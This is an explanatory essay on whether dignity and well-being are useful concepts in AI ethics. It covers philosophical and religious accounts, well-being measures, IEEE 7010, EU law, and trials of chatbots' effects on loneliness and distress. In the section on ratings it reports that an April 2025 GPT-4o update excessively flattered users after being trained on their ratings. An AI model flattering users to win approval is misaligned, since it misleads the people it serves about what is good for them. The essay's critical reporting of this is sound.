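Rueda and colleagues also raise a puzzle about critics' warning that autonomous weapons threaten human dignity. If dignity is an inviolable worth that every person has, no weapon can reduce it, so it is unclear what the threat is. Status dignity can be damaged, but critics who mean this kind of dignity have to specify the harm.

They suggest a charitable reading, in which people who denounce a violation of dignity most likely mean that someone treated a person as if they had no dignity, even though the person still had it. The German constitutional court relied on a similar distinction in the hijacked aircraft case.

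The answer works. A borrower who refuses to repay a loan still owes the debt, which is why the lender has a complaint. But critics of autonomous weapons must still explain which kinds of treatment ignore a person's worth. Any explanation will probably mention consent, humiliation or unequal treatment, the concrete values that the sceptics already wanted to discuss.

### Is dignity like socioeconomic status?

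Lamberton, a marketing professor, and three other researchers replied in the same journal eight months later with *Dignity, properly used, could be a useful construct in AI ethics* (Lamberton, Ruster and colleagues, 2025). They agree that people use the word carelessly but think this is easy to correct. They think anyone who uses it should specify which kind of dignity they mean, and whether they mean a designer's effort to show respect or a user's experience of it. These can differ. For example, a company might copy a feature that customers in one country found respectful, and customers elsewhere might take it as a sign that nobody thought about them.

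They also advise against replacing dignity with one of its components, and compare dignity to socioeconomic status. Income, education and occupation together form a person's status, but each can vary without the others. A retired teacher may have little money, and a builder who left school at 16 may have plenty, so a researcher who looked only at income would misjudge the status of both. On this view, autonomy, equality and fairness form dignity in a similar way, and none of them can represent it alone.

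The comparison succeeds against Macklin's proposal to replace dignity with autonomy. It is weaker against Rueda and colleagues, who want people to name whichever concrete values are at stake. A status score calculated from someone's income, education and occupation adds only convenience for a researcher who already knows all three. If dignity is like that score, the sceptics are right that the full list of values can replace it.

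Lamberton and colleagues reply that dignity still has its own definition and that researchers can measure it separately from its components. Research on status suggests how this could matter. Where people place themselves on a ladder of social standing helps predict their health, even after researchers allow for income and education. Similarly, a bank could ask customers it had refused a loan how respected they felt, how fair the process was and how much control they had. If felt respect still predicted who complained or stopped applying after the bank allowed for fairness and control, the bank would learn something new. Lamberton and colleagues recommend measuring both dignity and its components, but they report no such result for an AI system.

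The comparison fails in two other ways. First, socioeconomic status differs from person to person, whereas intrinsic dignity is the same for everyone, so a survey can only measure whether people feel that others respect it. Second, a high income can make up for little schooling in a status score, but good service does not make up for humiliation. Suppose a bank's customers rate it 5 out of 5 for speed, accuracy and equal treatment but 1 for its humiliating questions about their private lives. The bank would still average 4, which looks like a good score.

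Lamberton and colleagues seem to accept that dignity may rank below scientific discovery or efficiency in some uses of AI, and they suggest separate safeguards for those cases. This position makes it easier to argue reasonably about dignity, but it gives up the idea that dignity sets a limit no benefit can outweigh, which many of its defenders consider the main reason to have the concept.

Their last argument is that AI is complex, so the concept that guides it should be complex too. Unlike a stapler, an AI system raises many questions at once about fairness and having a voice. That is true, but a list of five clear values can address as many of those questions as one complicated word, and an engineer would probably find the list easier to use.

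### A foundation for rights

In *Is Dignity a Bad Idea for AI Ethics?*, Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics in California, defends dignity differently, mainly for its political role in human rights law. Governments that disagree about philosophy can still agree that every person has a worth that nobody may take away, and they can build protections against atrocities on that agreement. Green argues that anyone who wants to remove this foundation should first have a better one and show that it works.

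On this view, dignity is the basis for rights, not a separate test. A bank that has respected a customer's rights to privacy, equal treatment and an explanation doesn't also have to check for dignity. Dignity matters earlier, when people decide who has rights or whether a new technology calls for a new right.

*Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* argues against replacing this foundation with autonomy. If respecting people's worth meant only respecting their autonomy, neither voluntary slavery nor dire poverty would in itself violate dignity. The article accepts that adding basic rights to autonomy solves most of this problem, but argues that the sceptics' method can also be used to dismiss rights, since Jeremy Bentham and Karl Marx both thought people could do without them.

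Infants are another difficulty for Macklin's proposal to replace dignity with respect for autonomy, since they have no autonomy to respect. *Dignity as recognition respect* discusses British court cases about gravely ill babies, including Charlie Gard, and argues that dignity can extend to people who cannot reason about their own lives. A sceptic could answer that a baby's welfare is reason enough to treat it well. That is often true, but welfare gives less guidance on how to treat someone who can no longer feel anything.

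Green also accuses the critics of depending on dignity for their own right to speak. This argument is less convincing, because people can rely on a legal right while doubting the usual explanation of it. Green may also be arguing against a stronger claim than the critics made. Rueda and colleagues mostly object to "unspecific" uses of the word "dignity", and Green agrees that people should define it.

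### Tools for measuring and designing

Some researchers have tried to make dignity concrete by collecting examples of its violation. *A human right to assisted dying?* describes a list by the public health researcher Jonathan Mann, which includes a doctor who avoids eye contact, a slap in the face, rape, and the embarrassment of clapping at the wrong moment in a concert. The list shows how many experiences people connect with dignity, but a designer can't treat them all as equally serious.

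Surveys are more systematic. Lamberton and colleagues point to two measures of whether people feel that others respect their dignity. They cite a Dignity Scale by Michael Pirson and colleagues for the West and a set of five survey questions for the global South. Neither is specific to AI, but a bank could give the five questions to customers who dealt with a loan officer and to customers who dealt with software, and compare the answers. It would have to compare customers who received the same decision, because people who get a loan are likely to feel more respected than people who don't.

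Such a survey can also mislead. Customers who expect contempt may rate ordinary rudeness as respectful, and they may give a charming chatbot a high rating even when it sells them a bad loan.

Other tools help developers while they are still building a system. Lorenn Ruster, who co-wrote the reply to the sceptics, developed the Dignity Lens with two colleagues. It sets out different ways to think about dignity while developing an algorithm, and a data science team is building it into its everyday work. Ruster has also tried a routine of reflection about dignity with founders of technology startups, who reported benefits for themselves and their organisations. This is evidence that developers find the tools worth using, but not that the people affected by their algorithms receive more respect, and much of it comes from Ruster, who helped design the tools.

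*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports a somewhat more formal trial of a framework for "dignified" work with AI. Seven people who plan or manage radiation treatment for cancer took part in one workshop, and ten software professionals in another. They invented realistic situations, applied the framework's questions to them and discussed whether the guidance was feasible. None of the seven had helped develop the framework, which makes their opinions more useful. But all the participants were professionals, so the trial could not show how patients would experience the results.

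Moore (2026), in *Designing for dignity*, proposes a "Dignity Spectrum" on which designers can place their choices, and applies it to AI in healthcare. Like the Dignity Lens, it is mainly a way to get designers to think. None of these tools yet gives regulators a minimum score that a system must meet.

### Confucian, Ubuntu and Catholic accounts

Rueda and colleagues ask whether dignity, a concept with Western and Christian roots, can serve a global approach to AI ethics. Green replies that "ethics" and "artificial intelligence" are Western terms too, and that ideas spread because people elsewhere find them useful. The history of dignity is also not purely Western. P. C. Chang, a Chinese diplomat who helped draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, brought Confucian ideas into the discussions.

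The Confucian philosopher Mencius, who lived in the fourth century BC, contrasted the honours that rulers give, such as high office, with those that Heaven gives, such as benevolence and trustworthiness. In his view, a ruler can take back an office but cannot remove what is honourable within each person, which that person has to cultivate. This idea does not fit neatly under either intrinsic or status dignity, because everyone starts with the same potential but people realise it to different degrees.

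Mencius also observed that even a beggar will refuse food that someone has trampled on. A welfare office could insult people in a similar way if its software paid everyone the right amount but first treated each of them as a suspected fraudster.

Confucius complained that people think they are good children because they feed their parents, but they feed their dogs and horses too, and without reverence there is no difference. A Confucian assessing a care robot would therefore consider both how gently it washes an old woman and whether her son bought it to help him look after her or to avoid visiting.

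Ubuntu, a tradition of thought from southern Africa, starts from relationships. A well-known saying is that a person is a person through other people. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz interprets this to mean that human beings have dignity because they can share a way of life with others and care about how others' lives go. Other interpreters treat personhood as something people achieve by living well in a community, which is closer to status dignity. When South Africa's Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty in 1995, several judges appealed to ubuntu along with dignity.

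Suppose a lending app replaces a village savings club whose members lend to neighbours they know. The app scores people from their phone records, and may be fairer and more accurate than the club. Someone who thinks in terms of ubuntu could still object that borrowers have lost a relationship in which others knew them and had some responsibility for them.

The Catholic Church bases dignity on the belief that God created human beings in his image. *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a Vatican note on AI, says that dignity doesn't depend on skill or achievement, so an unconscious person or a suffering older person has it in full. Kant bases dignity on reason instead, and some philosophers therefore argue that a sufficiently advanced machine could have it too. The Vatican holds that AI is a product of human intelligence and that only a person can be a moral agent.

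The note makes dignity a criterion for every use of AI, and some of its instructions are specific. It rejects treating a person as identical with "a set of data" and says that decisions about a patient's treatment must stay with people. It also rejects using AI to choose who receives treatment mainly on grounds of cost or efficiency. A hospital could follow these instructions even if its managers did not share the belief behind them.

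Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in May 2026 in an encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching. *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) treats equal dignity and human rights as foundations, then sets out principles such as the common good and solidarity. This is close to Green's view that dignity supports other norms. According to Crux's *Leo says the use of AI must not inhibit human dignity* (2026), the pope warned against a logic of efficiency that treats people as a means to an end or as "something to be improved". The second warning seems to concern more ambitious plans to enhance human beings, since software such as a bank's scoring system doesn't try to improve anyone.

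There is little evidence on whether ordinary people in different countries value dignity in AI equally. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between imaginary AI systems for medical treatment, bank loans or education, each with different ethical features. Dignity ranked seventh of the 11 features, and privacy ranked first. Replacing solidarity, the least popular feature, with dignity raised the odds that people would choose a system by about 8%, compared with about 25% for privacy.

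No country differed significantly from the overall result on dignity. That doesn't prove agreement, because the samples were too small to rule out moderate differences and people may have understood the word differently. The study also included no African country.

All three traditions imply that a system that humiliates people is wrong, and most sceptics would agree. The traditions' emphasis on relationships and attitudes is more distinctive, because a list of rights, autonomy and fairness can easily leave these out.

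### A patient with nobody in the room

Suppose a man with no family or close friends is dying in hospital. The hospital offers him a nurse's company in his last days, but he chooses a care robot instead, and he understands what he is choosing. Every patient on the ward has the same choice. A doctor decides on his treatment, and the robot gives the right doses, turns him in bed and speaks to him quietly. He loses consciousness and dies two days later, and in that time nobody enters the room.

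The man consented, the hospital treated him fairly and the robot made no mistakes. He was unconscious, so he couldn't have felt lonely. Many people would still think someone should have sat with him for a while.

Macklin would probably answer as she did about the medical students. The man got what he chose, and no relative had wishes for the hospital to consider. Other people's discomfort is understandable, but it doesn't show that anyone wronged him. Rueda and colleagues would ask the objectors to name the problem, which is the loss of human presence. People could then discuss whether presence matters to a patient who cannot notice it, without arguing over what dignity means.

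The Vatican would say that the man's worth was intact while he was unconscious, and that the hospital failed to respect it by letting a machine replace the people who should have cared for him. On this view, his consent would not be enough to make this acceptable. A defender of ubuntu might add that the community owed him company because he was one of its members.

Lamberton and colleagues would have trouble using a survey, since the man couldn't answer one. They could still ask what the hospital meant to convey. Offering a robot because a patient values his privacy conveys something different from offering it because nobody thinks a patient without visitors is worth a nurse's time.

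The sceptics are right that "nobody should die without human company" is a more useful instruction than "respect dignity". But that instruction doesn't follow from rights, autonomy or fairness, or from the man's welfare. The most natural explanation for it is that he still mattered and someone should have acted accordingly, which is roughly what defenders of dignity mean. This gives the hospital a reason to send a nurse, though not an overriding one. If she is the only nurse on duty and a patient in the next room is calling out in pain, she should go to that patient first.

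## How is human well-being defined and measured?

Whether a nurse's visit could have improved the dying man's life depends on what well-being is. If it consists of pleasant experiences, a visit would have done nothing for him, because he was unconscious. If it consists of getting what one wants, a visit would have added nothing, because he already had the robot he had asked for. But if human company is good for people whether or not they notice it, a visit would have benefited him.

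These answers come from hedonism, desire theory and objective list theory, the three standard types of theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*.

### How each theory would judge a video app

Suppose a student opens a video app at ten every evening. The app recommends one clip after another, and she usually watches until midnight. She laughs a lot but sleeps too little. She has stopped going to choir on Tuesdays because she would rather stay in and watch.

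Hedonists measure a person's well-being by adding up their pleasure and subtracting their pain. Jeremy Bentham judged both by how long they last and how intense they are, so two hours of laughter would count for a lot, and a tired morning would count against it. John Stuart Mill thought that some pleasures are also better in kind, so singing in a choir might count for more than laughter.

Now suppose the student posts clips of her own singing, and most of her admirers are bots. If she never finds out, a hedonist would have to say that the deception does not make her worse off. Many people disagree, for the same reason they would refuse Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that makes people feel as if they are doing whatever they value most. They want to do these things, not only have the experience of doing them. Hedonists can reply that this attitude is useful, since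 people usually get more pleasure when they care about something other than pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism too quickly because of this one example.

A desire theorist would judge a student's well-being by whether she gets what she wants. By that measure, an app that recommends what she keeps watching serves her very well. Economists adopted this approach partly because choices are easier to observe than pleasure. Companies do something similar when they recommend whatever people are likely to click on or keep watching.

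The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case that casts doubt on this measure. A drug gives no pleasure, but anyone who takes it wakes every morning with a strong desire for more, which they can satisfy for free. Taking it would satisfy a desire every day, but nobody has a good reason to start. Similarly, if the app creates the craving it satisfies, hours of viewing are weak evidence that it benefits the student. Some desire theorists therefore give priority to what people want for their lives as a whole, or count only what they would want if fully informed. If the student wants to be someone who sings with friends, the app may be making her life worse even though she chooses it every evening.

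An objective list theorist would judge the app by whether it gives the student goods such as friendship and knowledge. She has lost touch with her friends from choir, though she may have learned something from the clips. Critics call this approach elitist because it implies that something can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy it. An engineer who replaced her comedy clips with lectures would deserve that criticism. On a hybrid theory, the lectures would benefit her only if she also enjoyed or wanted them.

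A company that wanted to know whether its app improved well-being would need different data depending on its theory of well-being. A hedonist would ask about users' moods, a desire theorist about their goals, and an objective list theorist about their friendships and what they had learned.

### Individual and societal well-being

The same app can also affect society, for example by making voters more hostile to each other. One effect can change without the other. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five new ways of ranking posts on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months during and after the 2024 US presidential election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the new rankings or to a control group that kept the platforms' own ranking.

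On average, the new rankings slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The rankings may have been good for society, but the researchers found no effect on users' mental well-being, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

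The experiment doesn't rule out that rankings affect well-being. The researchers designed most of the new rankings to reduce political hostility, could change feeds only on desktop computers, and received final survey answers from only 3,739 people.

Philosophers disagree about whether a group can have well-being beyond that of its members. The main AI frameworks mostly avoid this question, but they differ in whose well-being they emphasise. The EU expert group and the OECD mainly mean societal well-being, and the EU group's heading leaves out individuals. UNESCO focuses more on individual well-being, and AI developers' rules for their models are mostly about individual users.

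The EU-funded research project SHERPA tried to make the expert group's requirement easier to apply. In *Guidelines for the development and use of SIS* (smart information systems), Brey, Lundgren and colleagues (2019) renamed it "individual, societal, and environmental well-being" and gave each of the three its own section. This is useful because a company could otherwise point to the jobs its app creates and ignore the student's lost sleep.

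### Three ways to measure it

Researchers often measure well-being by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives. Mental well-being scales include more specific questions about how people have been feeling. Stray and colleagues used one of these scales, the WHO-5, which covers how often people have felt cheerful, calm, active and rested, and how often their daily lives have been filled with things that interest them. The OECD publishes indicators for many areas of life, including income, housing, health, safety and social connections.

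| Measure | What it records | What it could miss about the video app |
|---|---|---|
| Life-satisfaction question | One rating of life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10 | The student sleeps badly but still rates her life 7 |
| WHO-5 | Recent mood, energy, rest and interest, usually scored from 0 to 100 | She is cheerful but has lost touch with her friends |
| OECD indicators | Conditions and experiences across a population | The effects on one app's users disappear in national averages |

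Life-satisfaction answers also depend on what people expect. Someone who has adapted to poor conditions may give the same rating as someone who has much more. The WHO-5 is more likely to detect a change over a few weeks, but it mostly records feelings, so it fits hedonism better than the other theories. The OECD's indicators come closer to an objective list, but it is hard to decide how much each indicator matters, for instance whether higher incomes make up for weaker friendships.

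Researchers have rarely used such measures in studies of AI. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 768 studies of AI and well-being from 2010 to 2024. Only 28% were quantitative, and 54% were conceptual. Very few looked at subjective well-being, meaning how people feel about their own lives.

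Of the studies, 44% presented AI's effects as mainly positive and 46% as mainly negative. Their assessments were more positive for income and health, and more negative for inequality, employment and social cohesion. These figures reflect what researchers expected or concluded and don't measure how much AI changed people's lives. Only 1% of the studies covered the effects of producing and running AI, such as those on poorly paid workers who prepare its training data. An app could therefore be judged beneficial partly because nobody had asked the workers who labelled its videos how they were affected.

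### How IEEE 7010 works

The engineers' association IEEE published a method for assessing AI's effects on well-being in May 2020. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who helped write it, describe it in *IEEE 7010* as the first international standard of its kind. The method defines well-being broadly, as the "physical, mental, and social flourishing of individuals, communities and populations" within a thriving natural environment.

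An organisation that follows the standard carries out five activities:

1. It describes the system, its users and its likely effects, then interviews users and other people whom the system may affect.
2. It chooses indicators of well-being and puts them on a "dashboard", recording the source of each one and the reason for choosing it.
3. It collects data before people start using the system and again afterwards, both from them and from a statistically similar group.
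4. It analyses the data and uses the results to improve the system.
5. It repeats the process, improving the indicators and the data collection as it learns more.

The indicators fall into 12 domains: affect (feelings and moods), community, culture, education, economy, environment, human settlements, health, government, psychological well-being, satisfaction with life, and work. There are 128 in total, according to *AI Ethics* by AI-ALOE, an American research institute that develops AI for adult education. The indicators come from established surveys, but an organisation can adapt them, because many were designed for whole countries and its system may affect only a few hundred people.

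This flexibility is necessary, but it also lets a company choose the indicators most likely to make its product look good. Having to give reasons for each choice helps only if someone outside the company reads them. The standard is voluntary, and IEEE classes it as a "recommended practice", which sets out what organisations should do rather than must do.

*Developing and Evaluating a Design Method for Positive Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that the standard does not directly show designers how to turn the results of an assessment into changes to a product. For example, a team might learn that its app makes users lonely but not know what to change.

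### What happened when an institute used it

Schiff and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that there were no case studies yet. AI-ALOE has since provided one of the few documented uses, reporting in its *AI ALOE Newsletter Spring 26* (2026) that it has applied the standard to several of its own tools over four years.

A first review of Apprentice Tutors, an online tutoring system, found negative effects on well-being. The assessment team recommended changes, and the developers redesigned the tool. In later interviews, the team found that the redesign had dealt with the concerns.

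The results for SAMI, which introduces online students to classmates with similar interests, were more mixed. The team concluded that SAMI encouraged relationships and reduced isolation, but focus groups raised the question of how such a tool can help people connect without replacing chances to practise their social skills.

These cases show that an assessment can change a product, at least when the assessors and developers work for the same institute. They are weaker evidence that anyone's well-being improved. AI-ALOE bases its findings on interviews and focus groups and gives no figures from before and after the changes. The people in the SAMI groups were also alike in most respects other than gender and race.

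The institute has run controlled comparisons to find out how much help Apprentice Tutors should offer. Adoption was 50% higher when learners could choose when to get help than when the tool gave full support throughout. A similar comparison could have included a few questions about stress or confidence.

The standard is still active, but IEEE (2020) lists no current projects for the working group behind it. A separate group is meant to promote and extend the work. IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative* suggests that this group could produce guides, workshops and proposals for new standards. IEEE removes standards from its active list if nobody revises them within ten years, so this one may need a revision by 2030.

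### Testing a scheduling tool

Suppose a supermarket chain buys an AI tool that predicts how busy each shop will be and decides who works when. Shop managers used to do this themselves. The chain wants to know how the tool affects its workers.

Guillen and Teodoro (2022), who wrote about AI in factories, recommend regular checks on workers' physical and mental health, discrimination and loss of skills. The chain could check for the same things in its shops. Suppose it starts with just the WHO-5. It surveys workers before the tool arrives, for a baseline, and again six months later. It also surveys workers in similar shops that don't use the tool.

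| Shops | Average score before | Average score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool and extra staff | 56 | 62 | +6 |
| No changes | 57 | 59 | +2 |
| Extra staff only | 55 | 60 | +5 |

Well-being scores rose by 6 points in the shops with the tool. They also rose by 2 points in the shops where nothing changed, perhaps because the second survey took place in a quieter season. Subtracting that rise leaves an estimated effect of 4 points, though the chain might credit the tool with all 6 if it looked only at the shops that had it.

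The chain had also hired extra staff for the shops that received the tool. This is a confounder, another change made at the same time that could explain the result, because extra colleagues make most shifts easier, whoever plans them. The shops with the tool improved by 1 point more than the shops that received only extra staff, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

People who leave can also distort the result. Suppose a shop has 100 workers with an average score of 56, and ten workers, whose average was 29, quit because of the tool's unpredictable shifts. The average for the remaining 90 is 59, so the shop's score rises by 3 points even though nobody feels better. The chain should therefore compare the same people over time and try to contact those who have left.

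A mood score also needs other data beside it. The tool might suit students who like evening shifts but make childcare impossible for parents, and an average score would hide both effects. The chain could report results for each group and record how much notice workers get and how much their pay varies from week to week. Workers may not answer honestly if their managers can see their answers, so someone independent should collect them. Schiff and colleagues warn that information about well-being can be highly sensitive.

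A large employer can do all of this. It is much harder for a company whose app is already widely used, because the company has no baseline and can find few similar non-users to compare with users. Schiff and colleagues accept that linking a change in well-being to a particular system is difficult, but argue that this is a reason to improve assessments rather than give up on them.

### What EU law did with the principle

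The AI Act turned some of the EU expert group's seven requirements from 2019, such as human oversight, into detailed duties, but it did much less with societal and environmental well-being.

Article 1, which sets out the Act's purpose, mentions human-centric AI and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the environment. These aims overlap with the expert group's requirement, but the article does not mention well-being.

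The word "well-being" appears instead in the Act's explanatory recitals. One recital describes increasing human well-being as the ultimate aim of AI. Another, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 27*, lists the seven requirements as "non-binding". It describes social and environmental well-being as developing and using AI sustainably and "in a way to benefit all human beings", while monitoring its long-term effects on individuals, society and democracy.

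Hardly any system could meet that description if it were taken literally. For example, a CV-screening tool that helps one applicant get a job leaves another without it. The recital makes more sense as a general aim, and under it the principles should be applied in the design and use of AI models only "when possible".

It also calls for the principles to serve as a basis for codes of conduct, which Article 95 covers. That article requires the EU's AI Office and member states to encourage voluntary codes with clear objectives and indicators for measuring progress. The codes can draw on the 2019 guidelines and cover environmental effects and harm to vulnerable people. The supermarket chain could therefore sign a code that commits it to surveying its workers' well-being, but Article 95 does not require it to sign one.

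*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, suggests what such a code might contain. Some of its measures are practical, such as requiring an organisation to collect and audit users' reports about effects on their well-being and to have a procedure for dealing with unforeseen effects. Others would need much more care, such as having an AI system detect and discourage behaviour that may reduce well-being, including "polarised opinions". A critic of the government might reasonably ask who decides which opinions count as polarised.

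Parts of EU law protect well-being with binding rules. The AI Act's ban on manipulation can apply when a system seriously harms someone's physical or mental health. The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce risks that include serious negative consequences for people's "physical and mental well-being". If the student's video app were large enough, its owner would have to consider these risks when designing its recommendations.

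### Is well-being too broad to bind anyone?

Critics can argue that a duty to promote well-being is too vague to enforce. With 128 indicators to choose from, a company can nearly always find one that improved, and its opponents can find one that got worse. People also disagree about what makes a life go well, so a regulator who fined the video app for harming the student would have to explain why her lost sleep mattered more than two hours of laughter.

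Governments already regulate health and the environment without settling what a healthy life is. For example, the EU limits the amount of fine particles in the air. Particle levels are an imperfect indicator of health, because the same air can make one person ill and leave another unharmed. But inspectors can measure them and determine whether a city has exceeded the limit.

Similarly, New York City employment law requires fast-food employers to give workers 14 days' notice of their schedules. This sets a pass-or-fail standard for scheduling tools. The rule protects many workers from a common cause of stress, although it doesn't mention happiness and some workers may not care about notice.

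Once a well-being indicator has legal consequences, organisations may improve the number without improving well-being. If regulators fined employers whose staff had low WHO-5 scores, some employers would press workers to give cheerful answers. Employers could also avoid hiring people with depression. Rules about what employers do, such as how much notice they give, are harder to manipulate in this way than rules about how workers feel.

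The comparison with pollution also has limits. Scientists have studied for decades how fine particles damage health, whereas the evidence on many AI systems is thin and the effects vary more from person to person. The same video at midnight may keep a student awake and comfort a nurse on her break. Regulators could still set rules for specific, well-documented harms and require companies to measure the rest. A general duty to improve people's lives would be much harder to enforce.

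## How do chatbots affect users' well-being, and what must companies do about it?

Researchers have begun to measure how chatbots affect users, and lawmakers have written rules about specific harms. The trials so far have mostly found small average effects. The laws mainly address serious harm to a small share of users, which those trials were too small to detect.

### A month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest trials, run by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to use OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, then running on the model GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, though many used it for less.

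The team randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. Each group used one of three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and had one of three kinds of conversation. Some people discussed personal topics, such as what they were grateful for. Others discussed impersonal topics, such as the history of technology, and the rest talked about whatever they liked.

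Questionnaires measured loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4), socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use that damages other parts of life. These outcomes cover only part of well-being.

On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers can't tell whether ChatGPT caused either change or whether something else did, such as a holiday or a change of season.

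The comparisons between groups are better evidence. Among people who used the chatbot for equally long, those with a voice version ended up less lonely than those with text by 0.03 to 0.04 points, about a twentieth of a standard deviation, which hardly anyone would notice. People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. However, the voice groups chose to talk for longer, so comparing only people with equal use partly undoes the random assignment and weakens this evidence.

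The trial's best-known finding is that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers did not assign anyone to use it more, so heavier use may not have caused these differences. Although they adjusted for how lonely participants were at the start, someone whose partner moved out in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

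The average participant in the trial used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged just under 28 minutes, so the trial provides very little evidence about someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours every night.

### Better than nothing, worse than a person?

Other trials have included people who did not use a chatbot. In 2025 Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano reported on 183 people who spent ten minutes a day for three weeks either texting a companion chatbot, which acts as a friend or partner, or playing word games. They found no significant overall effect on participants' social lives, though a trial of that size could easily miss a small one.

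*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews several more studies. In one, college students used a wellness companion app for six weeks, and their emotional and general well-being improved compared with that of students who did not get the app. Some of that improvement could come from the students' expectation that it would help.

In another study, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. A trial published in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* in 2026 compared a chatbot with a human partner over a longer period, and found that texting the chatbot daily reduced loneliness less than texting another person daily. However, the people who texted each other had met briefly beforehand, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

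The effect therefore probably depends on what the chatbot replaces. Talking to one may be better than spending the evening in silence with nobody to talk to, but worse than phoning a sister. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of AI companions to lower well-being through less contact with people. This is a correlation, and people who already have little contact may be more likely to turn to a chatbot.

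According to *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), chatbots can be very useful to isolated people, but heavy, emotionally dependent use can worsen loneliness, particularly for users with little human support. The people who benefit are often the same people at risk, so a company cannot easily treat them as separate groups.

### How many users are in distress?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many weekly users show signs of serious distress when they use ChatGPT, but gives only percentages. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025), so even a very small percentage is a lot of people.

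| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row. The numbers are also uncertain because the signs are so rare. If a detection system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 1,000, it would produce 800,000 false alarms a week.

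These figures show how many people a bad answer could affect, but not that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. About one American adult in 20 seriously considers suicide in a given year, and many of them would use a chatbot anyway.

A trial can miss serious harm when it affects few people. If 0.15% of users show heightened attachment in any given week, a group of 981 people would include only one or two of them. Suppose a chatbot makes 990 people slightly less lonely, by 0.05 points each, and ten people much lonelier, by 2 points each. Average loneliness falls by 0.03 points, so the chatbot looks mildly beneficial.

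Much of the public concern about severe harm comes from individual cases. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. Such a case can show that a safeguard failed, but not how often it fails.

### How OpenAI changed its model

In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 doctors and psychologists. It wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses and trained the model to follow them. For example, if a user says they prefer talking to AI, the model should respond kindly but encourage them to spend time with people. OpenAI also added reminders to take breaks, made crisis hotlines easier to reach and sent sensitive conversations to safer models.

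The company estimated that responses fell short of its guides 65% to 80% less often. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, an automated system judged 97% of the new model's answers acceptable, up from 50% for the August version of GPT-5.

Clinicians saw a smaller improvement, with the newer model giving 42% fewer undesirable answers about emotional reliance than the older GPT-4o. The two tests used different conversations, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason not to rely on the automated score alone. The clinicians also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time about whether an answer was good.

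OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* named long conversations as a weak point. The company later reported that its newest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. All of these results are about the model's answers, and OpenAI did not report whether users felt better afterwards or got help.

### Why ratings and time spent can mislead

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days. The company later explained that it had used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra signal in training. In small tests before the release, users had liked the update, although some expert testers thought it felt slightly off.

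Users rate a chatbot's answer a few seconds after reading it. A man who asks whether to quit his job may prefer "trust your instincts" to a suggestion that he check his savings first. He might not find out which advice was better for six months, and nobody asks him for a new rating then.

Time spent is even harder to interpret. Across the whole MIT and OpenAI trial, people who spent more time with the chatbot tended to do worse. People used the engaging voice version for 6.2 minutes a day and the text version for 4.4, which a product manager could report as a 42% increase in use. A chatbot that solves a problem quickly may also be used for less time than one that doesn't.

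Short sessions do not guarantee well-being. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a study of companion chatbot users, found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. Problematic use was most common in two groups, which the researchers called "lonely moderate users" and "fulfilled dependent users". A company could miss the first group by looking only for very long sessions, or the second by looking only for loneliness.

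### Can a benchmark measure well-being?

Some organisations have built benchmarks, or standard tests, that score models on how well their answers support people's well-being. In 2025 Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other faith organisations, published the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which has 1,229 questions in seven areas, including relationships, health, money, character and faith. The best of the 28 models in the first round scored 72 out of 100. The benchmark's list of areas is close to an objective list theory of well-being. A user with no religion may wonder why a low score on faith should count against a chatbot.

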